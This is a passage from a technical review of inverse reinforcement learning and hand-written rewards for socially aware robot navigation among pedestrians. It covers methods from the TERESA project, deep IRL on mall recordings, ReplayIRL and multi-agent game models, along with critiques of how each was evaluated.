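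To learn the cost for such a planner, Pérez-Higueras uses the maximum entropy gradient described earlier. The algorithm estimates E[f] by running RRT* several times in each demonstrated scene with the current weights and averaging the features of its paths. This is convenient but doesn't quite match the theory, in which the variation among paths is supposed to represent people's behavior. RRT* produces varied paths only because it runs out of time. With unlimited time, every run would approach the single lowest-cost path, so the amount of variation depends on how much the computer can do in the time allowed.

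The cost's five features are the distance to the goal, a penalty for being near obstacles, and three Gaussians, one in front of each person, one behind them and one on their right. The proxemic cost, which was an alternative to the learned cost in 2014, is now part of it. The shapes of the Gaussians are still written by hand, and only their weights are learned.

To check the method, Pérez-Higueras generated 30 demonstrations with RRT* from known weights, then trained on 20 and tested on 10 in three splits. The learned weights were off by 7% on average. The error was 17% for RLT*, an RRT* version of a method that tries to give each demonstration a lower cost than any alternative, and 48% for the original method.

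The advantage did not carry over to paths driven by a person. *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino, 2018) used 300 paths along which an expert had steered a robot past people standing still. The two RRT*-based methods and a neural network with no hand-picked features all came about equally close to the expert's paths. Unlike the demonstrator in the artificial test, a human driver probably isn't minimising a weighted sum of the five features, so a better way of finding the weights would help less.

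Pérez-Higueras also tested the learned cost on the TERESA robot, against a standard planner that treats people as obstacles. When two people stood talking, the standard planner came within 0.42 m of one of them on average and spent about a fifth of its time within 1.2 m of the centre of the group. With the learned cost, the robot stayed 0.79 m away and never entered that area. None of the five features represents a group, but the front Gaussians of two people facing each other overlap, which gives the space between them a high cost. When two people were walking about, the robot spent 0.6% of its time within 0.45 m of the nearest person with the learned cost and 3.2% with the standard planner, though each planner was run only once in this test.

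Like Kim and Pineau's tests, these did not include a version with sensible weights set by hand. They also used time spent in Hall's zones as the score, and a cost made partly of proxemic Gaussians is likely to improve that score.

The group also modelled the expert's driving without using IRL to fit a cost. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues recorded nine runs for each way of going around or approaching a standing person, and estimated which combinations of distance and angle were most common. They then used the RRT* planner to generate paths that favoured those combinations. These paths differed from the expert's by an average of 4 to 9 cm. The researchers left user tests to later work.

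### Learning from bad driving

All these methods learn from examples of behaviour that someone considers good. Many different rewards can explain such behaviour, as in the two-path example, but examples of what not to do could rule some of them out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents a method, developed for TERESA, that learns from both kinds of example.

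As before, the model's average features must match those of the successful demonstrations. In addition, the method pushes them away from the averages of the failures. Each feature has two weights, and the reward uses their sum, w_good + w_bad. The algorithm changes w_good in small steps, as in ordinary IRL, and calculates the other directly:

w_bad = (model's average − failures' average) / λ

Suppose one feature counts the time steps a robot spends right beside a person, and the failures average six such steps while the current model averages two. If λ is 20, w_bad is −0.2, which makes being there less attractive. If the failures and the model both spend five steps at the target, w_bad for the target is zero, so the robot does not learn to avoid its destination just because some bad drivers reached it. The algorithm starts with a large λ, which almost cancels the influence of the failures,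 and reduces it gradually because the weights otherwise tend to swing back and forth.

In a small simulated world with one moving obstacle, the method learned faster than ordinary IRL and did better from new starting positions. It kept this advantage when the researchers increased the number of starting positions for successful demonstrations from five to 2,000 and used only five for failed ones.

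For the real task, an expert drove the telepresence robot up to a person 47 times while avoiding somebody else. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where a driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. Nobody knows the true reward for such a task, so Shiarlis and colleagues ran ordinary IRL on each collection separately and treated the two resulting rewards as the true rewards for good and bad driving. They then generated new demonstrations from both and tested which method recovered more of the good reward. Over six runs, learning from failure did substantially better. The methods were about equal when measured by the bad reward, so imitating good driving was enough to avoid bad driving.

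The result shows that the algorithm can learn from failures, but the standard of good driving came from IRL, and the people near the robot did not help set it. The researchers also relied on their own view of what was rude to decide what counted as a failure. They counted following a person as a failure, whereas Kim and Pineau's driver followed someone to get through oncoming people. Still, failures can give IRL information that pedestrian tracks lack. If the people being approached had labelled the runs, the same algorithm could have learned from their discomfort.

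### A hand-written reward from 2026

Hall's distances have returned as a reward for reinforcement learning in simulation. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, give each person a discomfort field that depends only on the distance d:

field(d) = Σ_k A_k · exp(−(d − μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

The sum has one term for each of Hall's four zones, with centres μ_k at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m and heights A_k of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With the paper's spreads σ_k, the field is about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.05 at 2.6 m. This field gives the program a signal much sooner than earlier rewards, which often applied a penalty only inside some threshold, when the robot was already too close.

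The program adds up the fields of everyone within 5 m and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. It then computes C, an average of these values over the surrounding floor that gives nearby places more weight. The social reward at each step is −15 times the change in C, so the robot loses reward as it moves into people's space and regains it as it leaves.

Approaching a person briefly lowers the robot's total reward very little. If C rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as the robot approaches someone and falls back ten steps later, the robot loses 3 points and then regains 3. Later rewards count 1% less per step, so the net loss is only about 0.3, compared with 10 points for reaching the goal. C is also averaged over a wide area. A spot half a metre from the robot has a weight of 0.99 and a spot a metre away has 0.96, so C depends more on how many people are around than on exactly how close one of them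 is. The reward is therefore better at steering the robot away from busy areas than at keeping it a particular distance from people.

The simulated behaviour fits that description, since the robots took wider arcs around the edge of the crowd. Soualhi and colleagues tested four rewards with two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, among 15 simulated people. These are the corridor results, with AttnGraph first in each cell:

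| Social reward | Reached the goal | Closest distance | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72%, 60% | 0.16 m, 0.19 m | 10.9%, 10.1% |
| Distance threshold | 67%, 66% | 0.34 m, 0.35 m | 7.9%, 8.7% |
| Relative velocity | 59%, 77% | 0.35 m, 0.61 m | 6.6%, 8.8% |
| Proxemic field | 74%, 80% | 0.67 m, 0.71 m | 5.5%, 8.2% |

The proxemic field did best on all three measures with both networks, and in a second layout, where people crossed a circle, it also produced the greatest distance. These results favor writing the reward by hand. A handwritten reward needs no demonstrations, anyone can read its parameters, and an engineer can make the robot more cautious by raising one number, although too high a value makes the robot reach the goal less often. But the robots collided with someone in 20% to 23% of the corridor runs, and the distances in the table come only from runs that reached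 the goal.

Soualhi and colleagues also tried a field aligned with each person's direction of travel, but it worked less well than the round one, which they suggest gives a smoother learning signal. The simulated pedestrians follow a collision-avoidance rule and have no preference about whether a robot approaches from in front or behind, so a field that accounts for the difference could not benefit them. The Seville group had found that orientation mattered with real people.

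Soualhi and colleagues measured social behaviour by distances, time to collision and smoothness, with thresholds that were lenient by Hall's standards. The paper's personal zone ends at 0.45 m, where Hall's intimate zone ends. A reward based on distance is likely to do well on these measures. The comparison did not include a reward learned from pedestrians, and the researchers leave a human preference study and trials on a real robot to future work.

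## Neural-network rewards learned from recorded pedestrians

In a weighted sum, a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. If people mind closeness more when their backs are turned, an engineer has to notice this and give turned backs a closeness weight of their own, as in the example with the railway platform and the hotel foyer. A neural network can form such combinations itself. It passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then bends the result, most often by replacing negative values with zero. Let "close" and "turned away" each be 1 or 0. The unit

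max(0, close + turned away − 1)

equals 1 only when both are 1, so the network can penalise that combination and nothing else.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train a neural network to represent the reward. The Gaussian processes that the Seville group used can also represent nonlinear rewards, but they take longer to evaluate as the number of stored situations grows, and complicated rewards need many stored situations. The time to evaluate a trained network doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it learned from, so it is practical to train on millions of recorded steps.

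### From a difference in visits to new weights

Maximum entropy deep IRL keeps the rule that a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. It changes only how features become a reward. One round of training goes like this:

1. The network computes a reward r(s) for every state s from the features of that state.
2. A planner works backwards from the goal and finds how likely each action is in each state under those rewards.
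3. The program follows these probabilities forwards from the walker's starting point and adds up E[μ(s)], the expected number of visits to each state.
4. It subtracts them from μ_D(s), the average number of visits in the recordings.
5. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, works out how a small change in each weight would change each reward. The program then moves the weights a small step in the direction

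∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

Suppose recorded walkers pass close behind someone on 10% of walks and the model does so on 40%, while both pass close in front on 30%. The difference, recorded minus modeled, is −0.3 for the cell behind the person and zero for the cell in front. The unit above outputs 1 for the cell behind and 0 for the cell in front, so the program lowers that unit's weight, which reduces the reward only for the cell behind. With a plain weighted sum of the two features, the program would have to lower the reward of every cell close to someone, or of every cell behind someone at any distance.

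If the network is a single weighted sum, ∂r(s)/∂θ is f(s), and the update becomes the difference between average features that Ziebart and colleagues derived. (The sign is the reverse of the earlier formula because the weights now belong to a reward.) In a deeper network, the last layer usually takes a weighted sum of the units before it, so training settles when those units have the same averages in the model and in the recordings, apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights. The network therefore matches the averages of features it has learned, but the averages of the original features, such as closeness, may still differ.

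Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial demonstrations generated from known rewards, with 30% of the actions chosen at random. It did about as well as the best earlier methods on an existing benchmark, and better on a new one in which the features interacted in complicated ways. Nobody can repeat that test with real pedestrians, because their true reward is unknown. The two-path example had more weights than the recordings could determine, and a network has far more. A penalty on large weights helps the program settle on one solution, but that solution may not be the one that describes the walkers.

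### Walkers in an Osaka mall

Fahad, Chen and Guo's *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (2018) applied the method to a much larger collection of tracks than the Freiburg group had used. Range sensors mounted above head height in an Osaka business centre had tracked about 3.25 million pedestrians over 92 days. The researchers chose a section where walls and furniture hardly affected people's routes and took 10 million single steps from it, in random order.

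Most of the network's input is a "social affinity map", which divides the floor around the walker into ten regions. Four regions make up a circle with a radius of 3 m and six make up a ring from 3 to 5 m, using the paper's example radii. For each region, one number records whether anybody is there, and six more record the average direction and speed of the people in it, each divided into three ranges. Three numbers for crowding, one for the distance to the goal and a constant bring the total to 75. Two layers, of 4,096 and 2,048 units, turn these inputs into a reward. The network has about 8.7 million weights, compared with twelve for Kim and Pineau's wheelchair. Training took about 20 hours.

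The learned reward predicted a walker's next step correctly in 96.6% of half a million cases. The paper gives no score for a rule that just repeats the last step, which might also do well in a mall where most people are walking straight ahead. A harder test was to simulate the complete walks of 1,500 pedestrians, and then to cut those walks to 4.8 seconds for comparison with published results for other methods:

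| Average error | Whole walk (16.3 m) | 4.8 seconds (6.2 m) | Lowest average among other methods, 4.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the path | 0.40 m | 0.12 m | 0.27 m (Social LSTM) |
| At the end | 0.81 m | 0.27 m | 0.60 m (social force model) |
| Where the walker turns | 0.41 m | 0.11 m | 0.15 m (Social LSTM) |

Fahad and colleagues warn that the other methods' figures come from different recordings, so the table can't show which method is better. The methods also use different information. Their simulation is given the walker's final position and the number of steps taken to get there at the start, while Social LSTM, a neural network that forecasts tracks, uses past positions.

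Fahad and colleagues also show simulated walkers falling in behind a leader, and a group of four splitting to let two people through and then closing up again. The study involved no robot or live participants, and they left both to later work.

Gupta and Gunukula (2024), in *Evaluating MEDIRL*, tried to reproduce the method and got an average error of 1.12 m. They found no public code, left out the social affinity map and used a laptop to train on 100 lines of data, so their result is very weak evidence of how well the original works. Their attempt does suggest that the published description is not enough to rebuild the system.

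### Risk features and a replay buffer

Steps 2 and 3 of the update require a list of all states and a model of how actions lead from one to another. The list becomes impractical when speed and heading can take any value. *Learning Goal Conditioned Socially Compliant Navigation From Demonstration Using Risk-Based Features* (Konar, Baghi and Dudek, 2021) replaces the exact calculation with an approximation from sampled runs. Its input sorts the pedestrians around the agent by collision risk and includes the direction of the goal. The method produced better trajectories than a classical algorithm and a reinforcement learning agent. In a comparison with similar feature sets from the literature, the risk features were critical to successful navigation, so the choice of inputs still matters with a neural network.

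Each change to the reward in this method requires many new simulator runs. Baghi and Dudek removed that requirement in the same year with a method they call ReplayIRL. Their reward depends only on states, because a track shows where a pedestrian went but not what action the pedestrian chose, and because a robot that can only drive forwards and turn may have no equivalent of a sidestep.

Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, is again hard to compute. ReplayIRL estimates it by importance sampling, which draws paths from a known distribution q and averages exp(reward)/q. Suppose there are only two paths, with exp(reward) equal to 3 and 1, so that Z is 4. If the program draws the first path 75% of the time, every draw gives exactly 4, since 3/0.75 and 1/0.25 are both 4. If it draws the two paths equally often, each draw gives 6 or 2, which average 4 but vary a lot. The program therefore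 gets a more reliable estimate when it draws each path with probability roughly proportional to exp(reward) under the current reward.

ReplayIRL takes half its sample from the recordings and half from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's earlier runs. The agent also uses this buffer to improve its driving, so updating the reward needs no extra simulation. For the recorded half, q should include the probability of each action, but that probability is unknown, so Baghi and Dudek substitute a constant. They admit that this is crude but report that it was good enough for training.

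They trained on one campus recording from the UCY collection, with 365 pedestrians, and tested on another campus recording, with 341, and on the shopping street recording, with 443. Each time, the agent took the place of one recorded person and tried to reach the point where that person's track ended. They compared ReplayIRL with an agent trained on a hand-written reward and with the method of Konar and colleagues, whose training time they had already cut from 72 hours to about 28.

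ReplayIRL's average features came close to the pedestrians' after about 100,000 steps in the simulator, while the older method's had only begun to settle after 10 million. Training took 7.2 hours, compared with 28.4 for the older method. ReplayIRL's agent also reached its goal without a collision more often, stayed closer to the replaced person's track, and entered people's intimate and personal space less often than either alternative.

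ReplayIRL's better performance than the hand-written reward is little evidence against carefully written rewards, because this one barely penalised intrusions into personal space. As published, it penalises a near miss only when the two centres are between 0.2 and 0.4 m apart, and by at most 0.004 per time step, while a step towards the goal at full speed adds 0.006. An agent could therefore increase its total reward by walking straight through a stranger's intimate zone, as long as it didn't touch anyone. Contact was also easy to avoid, because the simulated pedestrians were discs only 20 cm across.

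Both IRL agents also intruded on people less than the recorded pedestrians had. Baghi and Dudek suggest this is because many pedestrians were walking with companions, while the agent was always alone. A robot that kept more distance than people walking with their friends would probably suit strangers better, but it would score worse on resemblance to the recorded pedestrians. Baghi and Dudek did all of this in simulation and left robots to future work.

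### A reward map for a doorway

In *SoLo T-DIRL*, Xu, Chakhachiro and colleagues (2022) at the University of Michigan later trained a network on demonstrations by an operator steering a robot through crowds. The network computes a reward for each cell of a grid from four layers of information: distance to the goal, unmapped obstacles, people's predicted paths and social distance. The social distance shrinks as the crowd gets denser, from about 1.5 m at a density of 1 to 0.6 m at a density of 2, following a curve that other researchers had fitted to the Osaka recordings. Xu and colleagues reason that people are more likely to be comfortable at close quarters in a dense crowd, but the recordings show only how close people came.

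Their other addition is a measure of non-disruption, or how little the robot disturbs nearby pedestrians. For each demonstration, the program counts how often people near the robot suddenly changed speed or direction, and divides by the length of the robot's path. It then compares demonstrations in pairs and adds a penalty, which is larger when the more disruptive one has the higher reward. If the less disruptive demonstration has a reward of 2 and the more disruptive one has a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, it is 1.31. With this penalty, the learned reward can lead to better driving than that of an operator who sometimes drove badly. Xu and colleagues also ran the planner on a Fetch robot in a university corridor.

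Kathuria and colleagues, the most recent of these researchers, gave the network a picture of the scene instead of the named layers. In their setting, a robot and a person approach a doorway from opposite sides. The input is a stack of eight images covering a 6 by 6 m area: the red, green and blue parts of a view from above, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The network outputs a reward for each 10 cm cell, and the program computes a new map and path every 0.2 seconds. The robot follows the path using ORCA, an existing controller related to the reciprocal velocity obstacles in the Freiburg comparison.

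The training data came from 15 demonstrations that human experts made in a photorealistic simulator, not from tracks of ordinary pedestrians. The researchers generated extra examples from nearby starting points. They also marked places where the expert had stood still for at least three seconds, because the program would otherwise have had difficulty learning to wait.

The extra examples left the maps speckled, and a robot could get stuck on a cell that had a slightly higher reward than its neighbours. Kathuria and colleagues therefore added a smoothing penalty, which for two neighbouring cells is proportional to

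d² · exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the difference between their rewards and σ sets the scale. With σ at 1, the second cell adds 0.22 if d is 0.5 and 0.74 if d is 1.4, but only 0.005 if d is 4. The penalty smooths out speckles and leaves a large jump, such as the one at a wall, almost untouched.

They tested each program five times in 13 new arrangements of starts and goals around the same doorway. ORCA alone, following the shortest path, ended in deadlock in ten of the 13. A version with a hand-written rule to return to its starting point after ten seconds of deadlock succeeded in about 82% of runs, as did the network without smoothing. With smoothing, the network succeeded in 92%, or six or seven more runs out of 65.

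The time figures are more persuasive. In the arrangements that led to deadlock, the hand-written rule delayed the person about 20 seconds longer than the learned reward did, because the robot drove into the doorway before backing out. With the learned reward, the robot waited to one side from the start. A hand-written rule that made the robot do the same might have eliminated much of the extra delay, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not use a physical robot, which in a real building would need a way to obtain the view from above.

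### Pedestrians who cannot step aside

When Baghi and Dudek's agent takes a recorded pedestrian's place, everyone else continues along their original tracks. Suppose the original pedestrian did not slow down, and another person was following a metre behind at 1.4 m/s. If the agent slows to 1 m/s, the follower runs into it two seconds later. The simulator records a collision, but a real person would have slowed down or gone round. A similar collision can also occur if the agent passes an oncoming walker on the other side from the original pedestrian, since that walker's recorded track may lead directly into the agent's path.

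Such artefacts can distort the reward as well as the score. Suppose the recorded pedestrians spent 2% of their time within 0.65 m of someone. An agent with the same preferences might spend 4% of its time that close, because the recorded pedestrians don't make room for it when it leaves the original track. Training would then strengthen the penalty on closeness until the agent's share also fell to 2%. The fitted reward would overstate how much pedestrians dislike being close, and a robot using it among real people would be too cautious.

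Replayed crowds can also make the task too easy. As in the Freiburg test with recorded pedestrians, the others have already made room for the person the agent replaces, so a gap moves through the crowd towards the goal. An agent that stays in this gap is safe without avoiding anyone. This may explain part of the group behaviour in Fahad and colleagues' simulations. They simulated pedestrians individually, and if the companions followed their recorded tracks, the group would split whether or not the learned reward favoured splitting.

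An agent in a replayed crowd cannot learn that it disturbs people. If it cuts in front of someone, that person neither brakes nor swerves, so the agent is penalized only for getting close. Xu and colleagues' ranking would be useless there, because the pedestrians' changes of speed would be the same however the agent moved.

Simulated pedestrians who react would remove these artefacts, but the reward would then partly reflect the rules a programmer gave them. Recording people around a robot that somebody is driving avoids both problems but yields much less data. Kathuria and colleagues' simulated person did not replay a track, but it never backed off either, so the robot could often succeed only by letting the person through. If a robot that always waits met one of the walkers who gave way in Vassallo and colleagues' gymnasium, each might wait at the door for the other to go first.

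### What a table of weights made visible

A reader could predict from Kim and Pineau's twelve weights how their wheelchair would treat a crossing pedestrian, and could see that the reward ignored speed. Nobody could do this by reading Fahad and colleagues' 8.7 million weights. This matters less than it might seem, because a short table of weights can also mislead, as it did in the two-path example.

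A reward map is readable in a different way. Kathuria and colleagues could see the speckles in theirs, and an engineer can look at the map for a particular moment and see which positions have the highest reward. But that map doesn't show how the rewards would change if the person were a metre closer or walking faster. The only way to find out is to change the input and run the network again. Xu and colleagues' named layers are a compromise, since they at least make clear what the reward cannot depend on.

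### Personal space, or something that goes with it

Changing the input is also the simplest way to test whether a network has learned personal space. The test moves one person from 3 m away to 0.3 m, keeps everything else fixed, and plots the reward. For Fahad and colleagues' network, the result follows from the input design. With the example radii, a standing stranger 2.9 m ahead and one 0.3 m ahead fall in the same region and produce the same 75 numbers, so the reward is identical. Hall's intimate and personal zones both lie well inside that region. A network can therefore reproduce walks to within 0.4 m on average without being able to represent personal space.

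Baghi and Dudek's risk features include two circles around the agent, with radii of 0.65 and 1 m. If the plotted reward dropped at 1 m, that could simply be because the researchers chose that radius. A better check would be to retrain the network with other radii and see which version gives held-out tracks the highest likelihood.

Pedestrians keep apart partly to avoid collisions, so a reward that captures only collision risk would predict much the same behaviour in most recordings as one that includes personal space. The two would lead to different behaviour when someone is standing half a metre to the side of a straight path, with plenty of room on the other side. There is little risk of a collision, so only the reward that includes personal space would make the robot move over. One could test Kathuria and colleagues' network by replacing the person with a pillar of the same width. If the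 robot left the same gap, it would have learned how much clearance to keep from objects in general. Moving the door would show whether the robot had learned to give way or only where to stand beside that particular door.

Researchers can also test whether a method learns a preference that they know is in the demonstrations. In *Using Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Learn Personalized Navigation Strategies* (2019), Konar, Baghi and Dudek collected 30 demonstrations in a small grid world from people who kept to the left of an obstacle. The trained agent's visits differed noticeably from those of an agent without that habit. To test for personal space, researchers could program two crowds that leave the same gaps in a narrow corridor, one because its members dislike closeness and the other only to avoid collisions. They could then train a network on each crowd and compare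 the networks in an open hall, where the two crowds would behave differently. If the networks still behaved alike, corridor recordings would be unsuitable for learning personal space.

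## Dense crowds: a shared cost or one for each pedestrian

Fitting one set of weights to everyone's tracks assumes that a student late for an exam and someone out for a stroll have the same preferences. This may matter little in a thin crowd, where people seldom get in each other's way, but in a dense crowd people constantly have to weigh their own progress against other people's space. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* (Gonon and Billard, 2023) models this trade-off with one collective cost that everybody works to lower. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) gives pedestrians separate weights and assumes that each lowers only their own cost.

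### A feature that looks ahead

Like the Freiburg model, Gonon and Billard's cost covers the movements of everyone in an encounter at once. It has four features: acceleration, deviation from each person's preferred velocity, closeness, and the risk of colliding soon. Earlier features for avoiding people, such as Freiburg's 1/d², often depended only on people's positions, which aren't enough to determine the risk of a collision. Two strangers five metres apart who are heading straight for each other need to act soon, even though two friends can safely walk side by side at half a metre.

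For a pair on a collision course, the new feature is roughly

1/τ²

where τ is now the time in seconds until the two would touch if neither changed velocity. A collision two seconds away contributes 0.25, and one a second away contributes 1. For a pair who will miss each other, the feature is close to zero. Gonon and Billard adapted it from an "interaction energy" that other researchers had derived from crowd recordings. That energy drops to zero abruptly when a pair leaves the collision course. The learning method needs smooth slopes, so they made the drop gradual.

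The model was trained in two versions, one penalising the square of acceleration and the other its magnitude. To make the weights comparable, each feature was scaled by a fairly high value from the recordings. The weight on anticipated collisions was about 20 times the weight on closeness in the first version and 7 times in the second. Taken literally, these weights mean that people in the recordings hardly minded being near each other unless they were about to collide. If many of them were walking with companions, as in the recordings the Seville group used, the low weight on closeness is little evidence of how near a stranger may come.

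The feature also gives a slow approach a very small penalty. When a wheelchair is half a metre from contact, the feature's value is about 4 at an approach speed of 1 m/s but only 0.16 at 0.2 m/s. Gonon and Billard acknowledge that the cost function should penalise contact at low relative speeds more strongly.

### Examples that are only locally optimal

Maximum entropy IRL has to compare an encounter with all the alternatives to assign it a probability, which is why the Freiburg group needed so much sampling. Gonon and Billard instead use a method from Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), which considers only small changes to the recorded behaviour. It assumes that no small change would have improved the behaviour, although a completely different path might have. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every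 turn perfectly but takes a poor route. In a crowd, passing someone on the left and passing them on the right can both be locally optimal.

Suppose a walker chooses a single number, such as how far to step aside. Near the recorded choice, the cost has slope g and curvature h, where curvature is how fast the slope itself changes. If a parabola approximates the cost there, the log-probability of the recorded choice is

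½ log(h/2π) − g²/2h

The second term is zero when the choice lies at the bottom of a dip in the cost, and the first grows as the sides of the dip get steeper. Learning therefore means finding weights that put the recorded choices at the bottom of steep dips. With many choices, a matrix of curvatures replaces h.

Training is fast. It took four to seven minutes on 22 scenes from a shopping mall, each 4.8 seconds long, for a total of less than two minutes of crowd movement. But the method never compares passing on the left with passing on the right, so unlike the Freiburg model, it can't learn a local custom of passing on one side.

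The formula also fails if h is zero or negative. Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature that supplies curvature everywhere, then gradually reducing its weight to zero during training, so the final weights solve the original problem.

### Forecasts, and five trips along a corridor

Gonon and Billard tested their model on 99 scenes from the ETH recordings, counting a collision whenever two people's centres came within 0.4 m of each other. If everyone had kept their initial velocity, there would have been 38 collisions. The recorded pedestrians had two. The model had four with squared acceleration and none with plain acceleration.

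For forecasts of less than four seconds, both versions were more accurate than the Freiburg model. Gonon and Billard think the Freiburg model would probably be more accurate over longer periods, because it receives each walker's final position in advance. Their own forecasts also used some future information, because they inferred each person's goal from the later half of that person's track. They took the Freiburg errors from the published paper, which used ETH encounters from the hotel entrance, but they describe their own ETH scenes as coming from a university campus. The two sets of errors may therefore refer to different scenes.

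They then used the cost function to control Qolo, a robotic wheelchair, and sent it five times along about 15 m of a busy corridor at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. The wheelchair detected people's legs with a laser scanner and planned 4.8 seconds ahead for itself and up to three pedestrians. The pedestrians didn't know about the experiment, except for a supervisor who stayed nearby with a remote stop and, in one trial, deliberately walked into the wheelchair's path.

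The wheelchair completed four of the five trips without interruption. On the other, it tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom hadn't seen it, and the supervisor stopped it. Gonon and Billard attribute this partly to poor motion estimates and control, and partly to the collective cost, which made the planner predict that a distracted person would help make room. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* addresses a similar problem with a hand-written reward that discourages aggressive long-range plans when uncooperative pedestrians are in view.

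The wheelchair usually turned in a helpful direction, but pedestrians adapted to it more than it adapted to them. Twice, someone walking in front of it moved further away. Another time, a pedestrian had already turned aside so their paths would no longer cross, and the wheelchair then turned towards the path the pedestrian was about to take. Its plans sometimes switched between left and right, because the planner looks for the nearest dip in cost and nothing makes it stay with one side.

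These are qualitative observations from five trips. Gonon and Billard tested no other planner in the crowd and report no interviews with the pedestrians. The observations aren't encouraging if the aim is to keep robots from disrupting people, since the pedestrians did most of the avoiding.

### A game between pedestrians

Giving each pedestrian a separate cost changes the predicted behavior as well as the weights. Suppose two people reach a narrow gap together, and waiting would delay one by one second and the other by two. If both want to lower a shared cost that counts everyone's time equally, the person who would lose one second waits. If each wants to lower only their own cost, both would rather the other waited. Either person waiting is then a stable outcome, because once one goes ahead, the other does better to wait than to collide.

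Game theorists call such an arrangement a Nash equilibrium: nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, extended the idea to people who don't always make the best choice. In their model, as in Kim and Pineau's, person i takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q_i(s, a))

where Q_i, the action's long-run cost to that person, is now an average over what the others are likely to do. The others' probabilities depend in turn on what person i is likely to do. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities in which all these expectations agree.

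Chandra and colleagues apply this to pedestrians. Each person's cost is a weighted sum of features based on distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort. The program starts with a guess at everyone's weights, simulates the encounter and updates the first person's weights:

θ_i,new = θ_i + β(E[f_i] − f_i,D)

This is the usual feature-matching step, with step size β, applied to one person's features. The program then simulates the encounter again before updating the next person's weights, and repeats this until all the weights settle. It needs a new simulation each time because people react to each other. If a higher weight on closeness makes Anna swerve more widely, Ben can walk straight. His expected effort falls although his own weights haven't changed, so updating them from the old simulation would be wrong.

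Mehr and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. They compared it with a method that learned each agent's cost separately and treated the other agents as moving obstacles. The game-based procedure reproduced how close the agents were to one another more accurately in every test.

### Why straight walking breaks the calculation

Mehr and colleagues assume they know how each agent's actions change its position and speed. Nobody has an exact model of this for pedestrians, so Chandra and colleagues assume that people continue at constant velocity. They then approximate each person's cost near the current situation using its slope and curvature, as Levine and Koltun do.

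The curvature, h, determines how random a person's choices are. In the simplest case, the variance of a choice is 1/h. A curvature of 4 gives a variance of 0.25, so the person nearly always makes a similar choice. A curvature of 0.01 gives a variance of 100, so their choices vary widely. The variance is undefined when the curvature is zero, and a negative curvature gives a negative variance, which is meaningless.

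Pedestrians' costs often have almost no curvature. If the cost is the distance left to the goal, each metre walked towards it lowers the cost by the same amount, so the slope is constant. Chandra and colleagues argue that most people walk in nearly straight lines at similar speeds, which leaves curvatures so close to zero that the calculation fails. Head-on encounters could also produce negative curvature, because walking straight at somebody has a higher cost than veering to either side.

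The repair is a standard one from numerical linear algebra, called matrix conditioning, which adds a positive amount to the diagonal of the troublesome matrix. Adding 1 to a curvature of 0.01, for example, reduces the variance from 100 to 0.99. (The published formula adds the amount to the variances, which would make choices more random. The paper's description, that the repair reduces randomness, fits an amount added before inverting the matrix.)

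The repair makes the model understate how unpredictable people are. Someone strolling across an empty square might go almost anywhere, but the repaired model would predict a much narrower range of paths, and a robot relying on it could be too confident about where there will be room. Unlike Levine and Koltun's artificial feature, the added amount stays in the final model. Chandra and colleagues chose its form by rule of thumb and have no bound on how much it changes the predicted behaviour. They had already reported in *Towards Imitation Learning in Real World Unstructured Social Mini-Games in Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) that a similar repair made the model miss some of the ways people crossed.

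### The errors at a busy intersection

The main test used new recordings from an intersection on Speedway, a street on the University of Texas campus in Austin. The comparison included single-agent IRL, which fits one cost function to everyone, and seven neural networks that predict pedestrians' paths. The table gives the average displacement error along the path, then the error at its end, both in metres. The last column averages the five ETH and UCY scenes, and the last two rows show the networks with the lowest average errors.

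| Method | Speedway | ETH and UCY |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 0.26, 0.60 | 0.22, 0.36 |
| Single-agent IRL | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.52, 1.17 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.29, 0.69 | 0.19, 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.29, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.40 |

Separate weights gave the lowest average and final errors on Speedway. Chandra and colleagues report that they were more than twice as good there as single-agent IRL, but single-agent IRL's average error was only 1.5 times as large and its final error 1.3 times as large. The factor does exceed two when averaged over the five ETH and UCY scenes, or over all six scenes. The improvement over single-agent IRL was proportionally smallest on Speedway, although the argument for separate weights is that they matter most in dense crowds.

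The paper also ranks the method third on ETH and UCY, but that ranking matches an average that includes Speedway. On the other five scenes, the method is fifth by average error and first by final error among the methods that also ran on Speedway, always within 3 cm of the best.

The Speedway scenes are a bigger concern. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 20 pedestrian tracks, five in each of four directions, from which they made 500 scenes with three people each. Choosing three of the four directions and one track from each gives exactly 500 combinations, which suggests that most of the trios never met. If so, their tracks can't show how people make room for each other. Splitting the scenes 60/40 into training and test sets would also put the same tracks in both. The result still suggests that the method can learn from very few tracks, but it is weak evidence about how people move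 through a dense crowd.

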